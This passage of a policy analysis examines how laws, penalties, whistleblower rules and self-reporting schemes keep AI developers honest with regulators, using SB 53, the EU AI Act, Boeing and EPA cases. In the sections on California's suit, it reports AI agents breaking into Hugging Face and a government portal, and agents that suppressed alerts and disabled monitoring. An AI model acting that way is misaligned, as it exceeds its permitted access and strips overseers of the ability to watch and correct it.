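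The ban is also narrow in subject. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. If the worst that Larkfield's assistant could plausibly do was help rob one bank, misreporting its refusal rate might fall outside the ban. Most types of incident are reportable only if they caused actual harm, such as an injury. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, asked for the law to also require monitoring for such break-ins during model training and testing.

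A February 2026 dispute suggests that violations may be hard to prove. A watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the safeguards were unnecessary because the model lacked long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It also said that it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored the law, rejected OpenAI's interpretation. If nobody can measure the ability reliably, a court will struggle to decide whether OpenAI was wrong, let alone whether it was unreasonable.

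New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, closely follows California's law after amendments in 2026. It also bans materially false or misleading statements, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois SB 315 focuses more on detecting false statements, through the yearly outside audits and the attorney general's access to the reports.

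### European fines for incorrect information

Article 99 of the EU AI Act allows much larger fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, but only if a company supplies it in reply to a request. The request must come from a national authority or a notified body, an organisation that assesses high-risk systems. The maximum fine is €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies. Officials do not have to prove intent, although they consider it when they set the amount.

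For general-purpose models, Article 101 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for intentionally or negligently supplying misleading information. The Commission has had this power since August 2, 2026.

The word "incomplete" would help officials who asked Larkfield for all its results and received only the best five of forty runs. They would have more trouble if Larkfield had volunteered those five runs in a sandbox application and nobody had asked about the others. Officials running a sandbox should therefore ask their important questions in writing, even when the application seems to answer them.

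| Law | False disclosure covered | Mental state | Maximum penalty | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 1001 | Material falsehoods to the federal government; concealment where there is a duty to disclose | Knowing and willful | Usually five years in prison; $250,000 for a person, $500,000 for a company, or twice the gain or loss | Justice Department |
| California SB 53 | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or, for large developers, about following their framework | None required; exception for reasonable statements in good faith | $1 million per violation, for large developers | State attorney general |
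| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much the same as in California | Much the same as in California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | State attorney general |
| EU AI Act, Article 99 | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading replies to authorities or notified bodies | None required, but it affects the amount | €7.5 million or 1% of turnover | National authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | The same kinds of reply to the Commission about general-purpose models | Intent or negligence | €15 million or 3% of turnover | European Commission |

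### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53.

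The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Legislators intentionally gave it "broad, sweeping" language, according to AGORA's *California AG’s Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI*. To prove a fraudulent practice, the state only has to show that the public was likely to be deceived. It doesn't have to show that the deception concerned a catastrophic risk, which may be one reason Bonta chose this law.

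The complaint alleges that OpenAI falsely assured customers and the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. According to the complaint, OpenAI broke its own internal policies and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. As for OpenAI's dealings with regulators, however, the complaint mainly alleges that the company withheld information.

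The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages it had sent to outsiders, and that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes the complaint's broader accusation that OpenAI's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations" have hidden the extent of its violations.

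OpenAI disputes this. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). The state points to an OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian government health statistics portal in June. Pusateri also said the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem every major AI company has found. He told CBS News that the company's response to the attack was "extensive and transparent" (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

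No court has ruled on any of this. California wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Florida, which sued OpenAI in June over ChatGPT's risks to the public, seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

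The total penalty in California would depend on what the court counted as a violation. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 incidents counted once against each of the two companies, the penalties would come to $400,000. But a court can also count misleading communications as violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. OpenAI has far more customers than the number of doctors and patients who saw Johnson & Johnson's brochures, so counting communications could produce many more violations.

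The suit could also reveal more than OpenAI has disclosed so far. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a fuller account could emerge in discovery, when each side must hand over evidence. Myrow, who covers such cases, added that this depends on the two sides not settling before trial.

### A fine for false claims about AI

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has penalised companies for false claims about AI. Delphia, an investment adviser based in Toronto, told clients that its AI learned from their spending and social media data to predict which companies were "about to make it big". According to the SEC's order of March 2024, Delphia had no such capability. It made the claims between 2019 and 2023 in SEC filings, in a press release and on its website.

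SEC staff had examined Delphia in 2021, and the company then admitted that it had never used its clients' data in this way. It corrected some of its statements but kept making similar claims. It eventually paid $225,000 to settle, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The SEC did not need to prove that Delphia intended to deceive, because the main rule it applied requires only negligence.

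The case was unusually easy to prove because Delphia claimed to have a system that did not exist. A frontier developer is more likely to exaggerate the safety of a real system. The SEC would then need evidence of what the system could do and what the company should have known.

### From the maximum fine to the expected one

OpenAI's finance chief said the company's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025. At that rate, SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.005% of a year's revenue, while the EU's maximums of 1% and 3% would be $200 million and $600 million.

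However, a developer's expected penalty also depends on whether officials discover the lie and win a case, and on how much the court then awards. Under SB 53, the penalty depends on the violation's severity. If officials had a 30% chance of discovering the lie and then a 50% chance of winning a case, and the usual penalty was $400,000, the expected penalty would be $60,000. If the EU had only a 1% chance of bringing a successful case, even its $600 million maximum would mean an expected penalty of $6 million.

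The statutory maximum fine can also understate the risk, because it leaves out consequences that may matter more. A single false claim repeated in ten documents might count as ten violations. The developer might lose its clearance or face claims from victims. The employee who signed the false statement would probably worry more about prison than about a fine the company could pay.

### Employees who report

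All of these laws depend on detection, and insiders can help with that. In August 2026 a group of state attorneys general told OpenAI that it might have broken state and federal law. Their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) relied partly on accounts from four insiders familiar with OpenAI's training practices, who had said that the company ran many evaluations at once and that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data.

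SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish certain employees for reporting a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Developers also cannot use contracts to prevent such reports. An employee needs reasonable cause to believe what they report, but doesn't have to be right. Employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate.

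Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. PolicyRisk says they must give an employee who uses it monthly updates and brief their officers and directors every quarter. An employee who sues over retaliation can ask for a quick temporary order, and a court can require the employer to prove that it had another reason for its actions.

The main limit of the act's protections is that they cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. At Larkfield, that would include the safety team but perhaps not the technician who changed the administrator's password the next day. Legislators also removed the protections for contractors, though developers often hire them to test models. California's older whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to the government, so the technician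 would have some protection if he realised that Larkfield had broken the law.

If twenty people know about the password trial and each independently has a 3% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 46%. If only five feel safe enough to consider reporting it, the chance falls to about 14%. In practice, colleagues influence one another, so a company that frightens one employee may silence the rest. California's complaint accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Bonta's office asked anyone with relevant information to come forward when it announced the suit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

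SB 53 offers whistleblowers no reward. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. The same formula would add little incentive under SB 53, because even if it applied to a penalty of exactly $1 million, the reward would be at most $300,000. An AI researcher with valuable shares in the company could lose much more than that by reporting. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected employees and contractors who report breaches of the AI Act.

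### Does candour need protection?

OpenAI's own disclosures appear throughout California's complaint. The figure of more than 80 incidents came from the company, and NPR reports that it is higher than anything OpenAI had disclosed publicly. The complaint also cites OpenAI's October report that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. Another developer that had found 80 incidents might conclude that it should count fewer of them or tell officials less.

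The main argument for protecting developers from liability for what they disclose is that disclosure could otherwise expose them to legal action. US companies cannot refuse to hand over documents on the grounds of self-incrimination, because that constitutional right belongs only to individuals. Even individuals give up its protection when they volunteer information. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had deliberately done what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face, it would likely have broken federal computer crime law. OpenAI did not intend the attack, which could make a large legal difference, but few lawyers would advise a client to describe such an event to officials without some assurance.

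California's complaint also supports the case against immunity. If the state is right, OpenAI has withheld most of what it knows, and promising it immunity would reward it for disclosing late what it should have disclosed immediately. Developers could also easily exploit immunity for anything they report. Larkfield could hide a serious incident for a year, learn that a journalist was about to reveal it, and include it in an application the night before the story ran. People harmed by the incident might then lose their claims without having seen the application.

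Penalties for false statements can also encourage silence. In comments on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader argued that developers already have reasons to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. The reply was that a law can always give them more. According to another comment, the penalty is beneficial as long as developers are required to say something sufficiently detailed. SB 53 probably meets that condition, because it requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments. A voluntary scheme would have to set its own minimum level of detail for disclosures.

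SB 53 exempts developers' incident reports from California's public records law, but it does not give developers immunity. The attorney general can still act on the reports.

### Protecting true disclosures and punishing false ones

An authority can grant immunity for true statements and withhold it for false ones, as federal law already does for compelled testimony. When a court orders a witness to testify despite the right against self-incrimination, prosecutors may not use the testimony against the witness in a criminal case. They may still use it to prosecute perjury, a false statement or a failure to obey the order, so a witness who lies can go to prison.

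This protection also covers evidence that prosecutors find because of the testimony. Oliver North, a former White House aide, had this protection when he testified to Congress in 1987 about secret arms sales to Iran. A jury later convicted him of three crimes, but an appeals court set the convictions aside because his testimony might have influenced witnesses at the trial. The same rule would be too generous for AI developers, because a developer that reported an incident could argue that everything officials later learned about it came from the report.

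A narrower rule would protect only the report itself. Officials could not use Larkfield's account of the password trial as grounds for a fine, but they could still use the login records that predated it. Victims could still sue. The protection would apply only if Larkfield reported before officials asked about the incident or learned of it elsewhere, and if the report was true and complete in every material respect. Larkfield could have perhaps 30 days to correct an honest mistake. A developer that knowingly lied or left out a material fact would lose the protection and face a separate penalty.

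Protecting developers that report first reduces the penalty needed to deter concealment. Suppose an incident would cost Larkfield an $8 million fine, and officials have a 30% chance of discovering it if Larkfield says nothing. Reporting it would cost $8 million, while hiding it would cost $2.4 million on average. To make hiding it equally expensive, the state would need an additional penalty for concealment of about $18.7 million. If the state halved the fine for developers that report first, about $5.3 million would be enough. Both figures are well above SB 53's maximum for a single violation.

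Under such a rule, developers and officials could still disagree about what counts as a complete report. Larkfield might report "an anomaly in the handling of credentials", which is true, but most officials would learn very little from it. If that description were enough, Larkfield would gain protection while disclosing almost nothing. But if officials could reject any description they later found too vague, no developer could rely on the protection. The authority could avoid much of this by specifying what a report must contain, such as what the system did, which safeguards failed, who was affected and where the company keeps the records.

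## What has happened when regulators relied on firms' own reports?

Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has had an Audit Policy under which it reduces or waives the fine when a company discloses and corrects its own violation of environmental law. To get full relief, according to Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2008), the company must find the violation through a systematic internal audit or a similar system, report it in writing within 21 days, and usually correct it within 60. It must also come forward before the agency would probably have found the violation anyway. In return, the agency loosely assures the company that it won't refer the case for criminal prosecution. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that caused serious harm.

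Nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations between 1997 and 2003. Some had mislabelled hazardous materials or failed to report toxic emissions. Others had shipped hazardous waste to unauthorised sites or never installed the pollution controls the law required.

### Spills and inspections after a disclosure

To find out whether these facilities behaved better afterwards, Toffel and Short compared 688 that had disclosed violations with about 19,300 that had not. They matched each discloser with facilities in the same industry that had the same record of inspections, violations and enforcement in the two years before it disclosed. Their main measure was the number of accidental releases of toxic chemicals, for example from a ruptured tank, at facilities that had to report them.

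After disclosing, facilities had 20% fewer releases than expected from the comparison group, or about 0.35 fewer a year, compared with a previous average of 1.7. The reduction was 23% at facilities with clean records but only 7% at those with recent violations, and the 7% could easily have been chance. The difference between the two groups was borderline significant (*p* = 0.06), so the study gives better evidence that facilities with clean records improved than that facilities with recent violations did not.

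The EPA had not promised to inspect disclosers less often, but regulators did. Inspections fell by 17% overall and by 23% at facilities with clean records, but there was no detectable drop at those with poor records. One inspector told the researchers she would be less suspicious of a company that came forward, while another said he would be more suspicious, because a facility that makes one mistake is probably making others. In the published version of the paper, Toffel and Short (2011) conclude that disclosers improved both their compliance and their environmental performance, so the lighter scrutiny was justified.

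Their explanation resembles Spence's account of education as a signal. Admitting a violation draws officials' attention, which should worry a facility that is hiding worse violations more than it worries an otherwise clean one. But facilities with poor records disclosed too, so officials could rely on a disclosure only when they also knew the facility's history. An authority reviewing a new AI developer would have no such history to check.

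The result also depends on companies' honesty because the facilities themselves reported the toxic releases. A manager who learned that disclosure brought fewer inspections might have taken better care of the tanks or become lax about recording leaks, and we can't tell which from the figures.

Other research on voluntary programmes is less encouraging. Toffel and Short acknowledge that most studies found little connection between self-regulation and measurable improvement, and they cite a review that found participants in voluntary environmental programmes did no better than non-participants. The Audit Policy requires more of companies than most of those programmes, since they must disclose their own violations to take part.

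### Does the threat of inspection produce confessions?

*Coerced Confessions* (Toffel 2008) presents evidence that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if they had recently faced inspections or enforcement. This is because a company that thinks an inspector will probably find a violation gives up little by reporting it and gets a smaller fine.

*Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment*, by contrast, found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased use of the policy. It compared all 551 companies that disclosed violations in the two years from October 1998 with a random sample of 551 that had not used the policy. However, the violations of the companies in the second group had come to light in some other way, presumably often through an inspection. Comparing disclosers with companies that regulators had already caught could hide the effect of inspections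 on everyone else. Toffel's result is therefore more persuasive on this point, though it doesn't show that more inspections alone would lead companies to disclose the most serious violations.

Companies seem to report mainly their less serious violations. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared violations disclosed under the EPA's self-audit policy with those the agency detected through ordinary enforcement. The typical disclosed violation was relatively minor, and more likely to concern reporting than emissions. Pfaff and Sanchirico therefore questioned the agency's claims of success. The policy excludes violations that cause serious harm, which must explain part of the difference, and internal audits may be better at finding missing paperwork. But a company could also be reporting small violations to look cooperative while it hides large ones.

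Under an AI scheme on the same terms, Larkfield might disclose that it filed a test report late, but not that it ran the password trial. A count of disclosures would make such a scheme look successful. Officials would learn more by comparing what developers disclose with what inspectors find at the same companies.

The Audit Policy also operates alongside compulsory environmental law, under which a factory that discloses nothing still faces inspections and fines. An AI developer that ignores a voluntary pre-clearance scheme may face neither, so the same discount on penalties would give it less reason to disclose.

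### Boeing and the 737 Max

The EPA depends on companies to report violations. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) goes further and lets aircraft manufacturers do part of the certification. An authorised manufacturer selects and pays the employees who check designs against the safety rules and approve them on the FAA's behalf. FAA staff supervise the arrangement and make the decisions they consider most important themselves. For the 737 Max, the agency delegated most of the certification work to Boeing.

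The arrangement saves the agency from employing a specialist in every part of an aircraft, but it also has employees judge their employer's product. Regulators were still worried about this long after the Max crashes. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for safety violations that included interfering with safety officials' independence, according to Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026).

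The criminal case, however, concerned something Boeing told the FAA directly. The Max had new software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without the pilot acting. Boeing first designed it to operate only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres, but in 2016 engineers extended it to low speeds, such as those shortly after take-off.

A separate part of the FAA, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decided how much training pilots would need. Boeing had marketed the Max as an update that experienced 737 pilots could fly with little extra training, according to WTOP's *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026). If the group had required simulator training, the plane would have cost airlines more to adopt.

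In November 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the Max, Mark Forkner, noticed in a simulator that MCAS was operating at low speed. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". According to the facts that Boeing accepted in its 2021 settlement, the two men then failed to correct what they had told the Aircraft Evaluation Group. The group left MCAS out of its report on pilot training, and airlines' manuals did not mention it either.

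Forkner's original statement may have been an honest mistake. The deception that prosecutors described began when he learned it was wrong and let the FAA keep relying on it, much as Larkfield would if it never mentioned its assistant's new web browser. The deception took almost no effort because it required no forged test or false log.

The settlement also records that other Boeing employees disclosed the low-speed change to FAA officials who judged whether the aircraft itself met safety standards. The officials who decided on training did not know about it. An AI authority could make the same mistake if a developer told the authority's cyber evaluators about a new ability but the officials who wrote the conditions of clearance never heard about it. A single record of changes that every reviewer could read would reduce this risk.

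### How the deception came out, and what it cost

No inspector or whistleblower exposed the concealment in time. On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air flight crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing 189 people. The Aircraft Evaluation Group learned only after this crash that MCAS could operate at low speed. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed, killing 157, and authorities around the world grounded the Max. Boeing found Forkner's messages and gave them to prosecutors early in 2019, but the FAA did not receive them until October.

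In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the government and immediately agreed to defer prosecution. Boeing promised to improve its compliance and pay about $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines and $500 million to victims' families. The criminal fine was $243.6 million, equal to what prosecutors calculated Boeing had saved by avoiding simulator training.

A fine equal to the gain can deter a company by itself only if the company is certain to pay it. If Boeing had a 30% chance of paying, its expected fine would have been $73 million, for a lie that saved it $243.6 million. Compensation and the grounding cost Boeing far more than the fine, but those losses resulted from the crashes rather than the lie, so an employee who thought MCAS was safe would not have expected them.

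The settlement was due to expire on January 7, 2024. Two days earlier, a panel came off an Alaska Airlines 737 Max in flight, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) recounts. In May, the Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the terms. After the change of administration, prosecutors dropped their demand for a guilty plea. Under a new deal made in 2025, Boeing would pay another $243.6 million fine and $444.5 million to families, and spend $455 million on compliance, safety and quality.

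The two fines together are twice the estimated saving. For a company that kept the saving, the fines alone would make the lie unprofitable only if the company thought it had at least a 50% chance of paying both.

O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025, although he thought the deal failed to ensure the necessary accountability. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the families' challenge on March 31, 2026. On May 26 it declined to rehear the case, saying it had no jurisdiction to review the dismissal (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). Boeing therefore has no criminal conviction for deceiving the FAA over MCAS.

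Prosecutors had defended the deal partly by arguing that a jury might acquit the company. A jury did acquit Forkner, the only person they charged over the deception, in 2022. The families' lawyer, Paul Cassell, who wrote the Volokh Conspiracy account, argues that the settlements let Boeing off lightly and that prosecutors never properly consulted the victims. Boeing's lawyer told the appeals court that more than 60 other families had supported the 2025 deal.

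The two victims' funds total $944.5 million (AVweb, *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*), or about $2.7 million for each person killed. The civil cases have continued separately. In August 2026, the widow of one passenger heard Boeing admit full responsibility for the Ethiopian crash in a public courtroom for the first time (Finn, 2026, *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash*).

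We know about this case only because of two crashes, so we can't infer much from it about how often companies deceive regulators. It is more useful for understanding how deception can happen under close supervision. The two employees did not correct the record even though Boeing needed the FAA's approval to sell the plane and dealt with its officials constantly.

### The FDA's attempt to clear companies

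The FAA assumed that Boeing was competent and careful enough to check much of its own work. In 2017 the FDA began testing a more explicit version of that idea for software that counts as a medical device, such as an app that treats insomnia. Under its Software Precertification pilot, officials would assess the company first. A company that did well could then bring products to market after a shorter review, or with no review for some lower-risk products.

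The attraction was speed, because a software company may update a product every few weeks, while the ordinary review takes months and covers one device at a time. More than 100 companies volunteered, and the FDA chose nine, including Apple, Samsung, Roche and Pear Therapeutics, a small maker of treatment apps.

The FDA planned to judge a company on patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and a "proactive culture". It would then decide how much review each product needed based on the product's risk. After release, the company would supply data on how the product performed, so officials could check whether their trust was justified. Staff tried out company appraisals and compared the shorter review with the ordinary one, partly with applications the agency had already decided.

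The agency's legal powers limited the pilot. American law requires the FDA to judge whether a particular device is safe and effective. It does not provide for certifying a company, or specify what information officials may demand before doing so. In 2018, three Democratic senators questioned whether the agency had the authority to run such a scheme. To stay within the law, the FDA used an existing route for new types of device, but few of the nine companies had a suitable product.

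In September 2022 the FDA concluded that the approach was not practical under its existing powers and that a new approach would need legislation. Later that year Congress gave a legal basis to change control plans, which each cover a single product, but it did not create company certificates.

The pilot therefore shows more about the law than about whether companies report honestly. Every product still had to satisfy the ordinary rules, so a company could gain little by exaggerating how good its culture was or hiding a failed test. The pilot did not show what companies would do if a good appraisal let them skip a review. The FDA had also picked a small group of volunteers, who knew officials were watching them.

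Ball wants his private regulators to assess AI developers in a similar way, as whole companies. But Boeing might well have passed such an assessment in 2016. It had decades of experience and a large safety staff, and the deception that prosecutors described involved two employees and one piece of software. A favorable assessment of a company can help officials decide where to look first, but they still need facts about the product. An authority would also need legal power to withdraw a company's certificate and a way to learn when the company had changed.

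### Voluntary commitments by AI developers

AI developers have made public promises to governments without receiving any certificate in return. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments included testing models before release, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights from theft, and reporting publicly on what the models could do.

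Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked how many of these promises the 16 companies had demonstrably kept by the end of 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. A company got one point for each indicator that its own public documents showed it had met, and zero for the others. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, agreed on 76%, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

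The average score was about 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 76.7% and Microsoft at 73.3%. Apple scored 13.3%, though it had had the least time. Companies did best on marking AI-generated audio and images so that people can identify them, with an average of 92.2%, but many got those points only because they made no models that generate audio or images. They did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The average for that category was 17% in the paper's summary but 22.9% in its detailed results.

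Other scores suggest that companies were more willing to show they had kept a promise when it benefited them. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which also helps sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through their agreements with the AI Safety Institute. No company met the indicator on helping citizens understand the technology.

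A low score does not prove that a company broke its commitments. Only the promise of public reporting required companies to publish evidence, and there are good reasons not to describe security measures in detail. A company that protected its model weights well but said nothing about it would have scored zero. Some promises also made little sense for a few signatories that mostly did not develop models.

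High scores, by contrast, can overstate what a company does. Wang and colleagues relied on companies' own disclosures, so a company could earn a point with a false statement. They also gave credit for a constructive step even when the company's other conduct contradicted it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because of a partnership with a child-safety organisation, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The study carefully measures what companies claim in public, but an evaluator would need access to their files to learn how much of it is true.

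Vague wording made the promises harder to check. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than the current industry frontier, so a company slightly behind its rivals could keep releasing models without being bound. The September version instead covered models more powerful than the company's own best one. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had complied, and suggest that companies publish a progress report after six months.

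### Late and missing safety reports

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including some White House signatories, made more specific promises. Before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, they would publish frameworks explaining how they would handle severe risks. They would also say what level of risk would be intolerable and what they would do if a model approached it.

A deadline made it easier to see when a company fell short. In February 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI published only a draft, which covered unspecified future models. It gave itself three months to finish, missed that deadline too, and published a final version in August.

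Reports on individual models were uneven too. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling the release experimental, but did not publish its model card, the equivalent of a system card, until about three weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its card in August.

In each case, the developer decided whether its promise applied, and customers could use the model before outsiders could read the safety results. A report that arrives three weeks after release can't help anyone decide whether to release the model. A late report can still be honest, though, and GPT-4.1 may have posed no new danger.

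In 2026 outsiders still had trouble checking what developers published. Abraham and Bucknall found that customers could not verify that they were using the model described in the safety report. The White House Accord of September 2026 again relied on voluntary commitments, and the companies hire the auditors.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has turned the Seoul promise to publish a framework into a legal duty for large developers. In the February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, critics could therefore accuse OpenAI of breaking a law rather than just a promise, but they still disagreed with the company about what its framework required.

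### Comparing the four cases

| Case | Chance of inspection | Cost of lying | Penalty for lying | Value of staying in the scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPA Audit Policy | Inspections continue by law, but less often for disclosers with clean records | Low for a violation that leaves no obvious trace | Ordinary fines, without the discount, if regulators find the violation | Smaller fines and, for some, fewer inspections |
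| Boeing and the FAA | Frequent contact with officials, who relied on Boeing to report changes | Close to zero, since the employees only had to stay silent | Two fines of $243.6 million, besides compensation | Very high, since Boeing could not sell the plane without approval |
| FDA pilot | Ordinary review of each product continued | Not tested | No separate penalty in the pilot | A shorter review in future, which never became generally available |
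| AI commitments | No official inspections under the commitments | Low where the wording is vague | None in the commitments; state fines from 2026 for some false statements | Reputation and perhaps less pressure for new laws |

Boeing had the most to lose, but this did not protect the FAA. Because certification was valuable, the company had reason to keep the agency's trust and also to avoid anything that might delay approval. A large reward encourages honesty only if a company expects officials to discover a lie and withdraw the reward.

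The environmental cases suggest that inspections lead companies to make some disclosures they otherwise wouldn't. The AI commitments had no inspections. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but 11 gave too little public evidence to score any points on protecting model weights. These differences fit the idea that detection matters, but they don't prove it, because the four schemes differ in too many other ways. Aircraft manufacturers, chemical plants and AI developers face different costs, and only the EPA studies compared participants with similar companies outside the scheme.

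In the Boeing case, and probably in many environmental cases, the easiest way to deceive regulators was to leave out a fact. A higher fine for false statements would have done little to prevent this unless firms also had a duty to report that fact. An agreement with an AI developer could create such a duty by listing critical assumptions, as an advance pricing agreement does, and requiring the developer to tell every reviewing office when one of them no longer holds.

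### Who volunteers, and which lies nobody finds

Firms that volunteer differ from those that don't. The first seven companies to sign the White House commitments scored 69% on average, while the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 44.6%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, although signing earlier may have given the first group more time. Wang and colleagues think the first group's practices probably already fitted the commitments better. If so, we can't infer much from the difference about whether signing changed any firm's behaviour.

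Suppose five developers each have a 1% chance of a serious accident and five others each have a 20% chance. If only the first five join a scheme, its members can expect far fewer accidents than the others, even if the scheme has no effect on safety. Officials might then extend it to the other five and be surprised when the accidents continue.

Toffel and Short reduced this problem by matching facilities on their past records and following each one over time. But a facility that hired a more careful manager might both disclose a violation and have fewer leaks, and its past record would not show the change. The disclosure would then be a sign of the improvement rather than its cause. Inspectors could still use disclosures to decide which facilities to visit, but the finding would not justify pushing reluctant companies into the programme to improve them.

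All four records leave out undetected lies. If 100 of 1,000 applicants lied in one scheme and officials caught 5% of them, that scheme would report five cases of deception. If 20 of 1,000 lied in another and officials caught half, it would report ten and look twice as bad, even though fewer of its applicants lied. For the same reason, the small number of revoked and cancelled tax agreements may not mean that few applicants lied.

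An authority can estimate how many lies it is missing by thoroughly checking a random sample of applications, including ones that look ordinary. If it examined 50 of the 1,000 applications in the first scheme closely enough to expose every lie, it would expect to find five liars. It could then estimate that about 100 applicants had lied, with a wide margin of error. None of the four schemes has published such an estimate.

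## Can a scheme stay honest without heavy penalties?

An authority that misses many lies can search harder or punish the liars it finds more severely. Harsher punishment usually costs less than more searching, and the economist Gary Becker made the classic case for relying on it. In *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), Becker assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and money. The state chooses how much to spend on catching offenders and how harshly to punish them, aiming to minimise the combined cost of offences, enforcement and punishment.

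### A large fine in place of inspections

Suppose 100 developers apply for a clearance worth $10 million to each of them. Each spends $2 million on disclosure, and lying costs nothing extra. A thorough check costs officials $500,000 and always exposes a lie. If officials check 30 applications at random, they spend $15 million and need a fine of about $16.7 million to deter lying. If they check only six, they spend $3 million and need a fine of about $123 million. A liar can expect to gain nothing under either policy, but the second saves officials $12 million.

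By the same reasoning, checking three applications is better than checking six, and checking one is better still. Becker treated fines as costless. In *Theory and estimation in models of crime and its social control*, Carr-Hill and Stern showed that his model then has no finite optimum, because the state can always save a little more by raising the fine and inspecting less. They concluded that only some idea of retribution can explain the penalties states actually use.

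In the example, the fine depends on what the liar gains. Friedman (1981) quotes a different rule from the legal scholar Richard Posner, which sets the fine at the harm to society divided by the chance that the offender will pay. If a false clearance causes $20 million of harm and the developer has a 10% chance of paying, the fine should be $200 million. A dangerous AI system could do far more harm than its developer could earn from it, so the fine would often be larger under Posner's rule.

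### What limits the size of a fine

A developer worth $20 million cannot pay a $123 million fine. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) caps the fine at the offender's wealth and shows that fines deter too little when that wealth is less than the harm. To deter the developer in the example, officials would have to check at least 27% of applications, so they could save very little on inspections.

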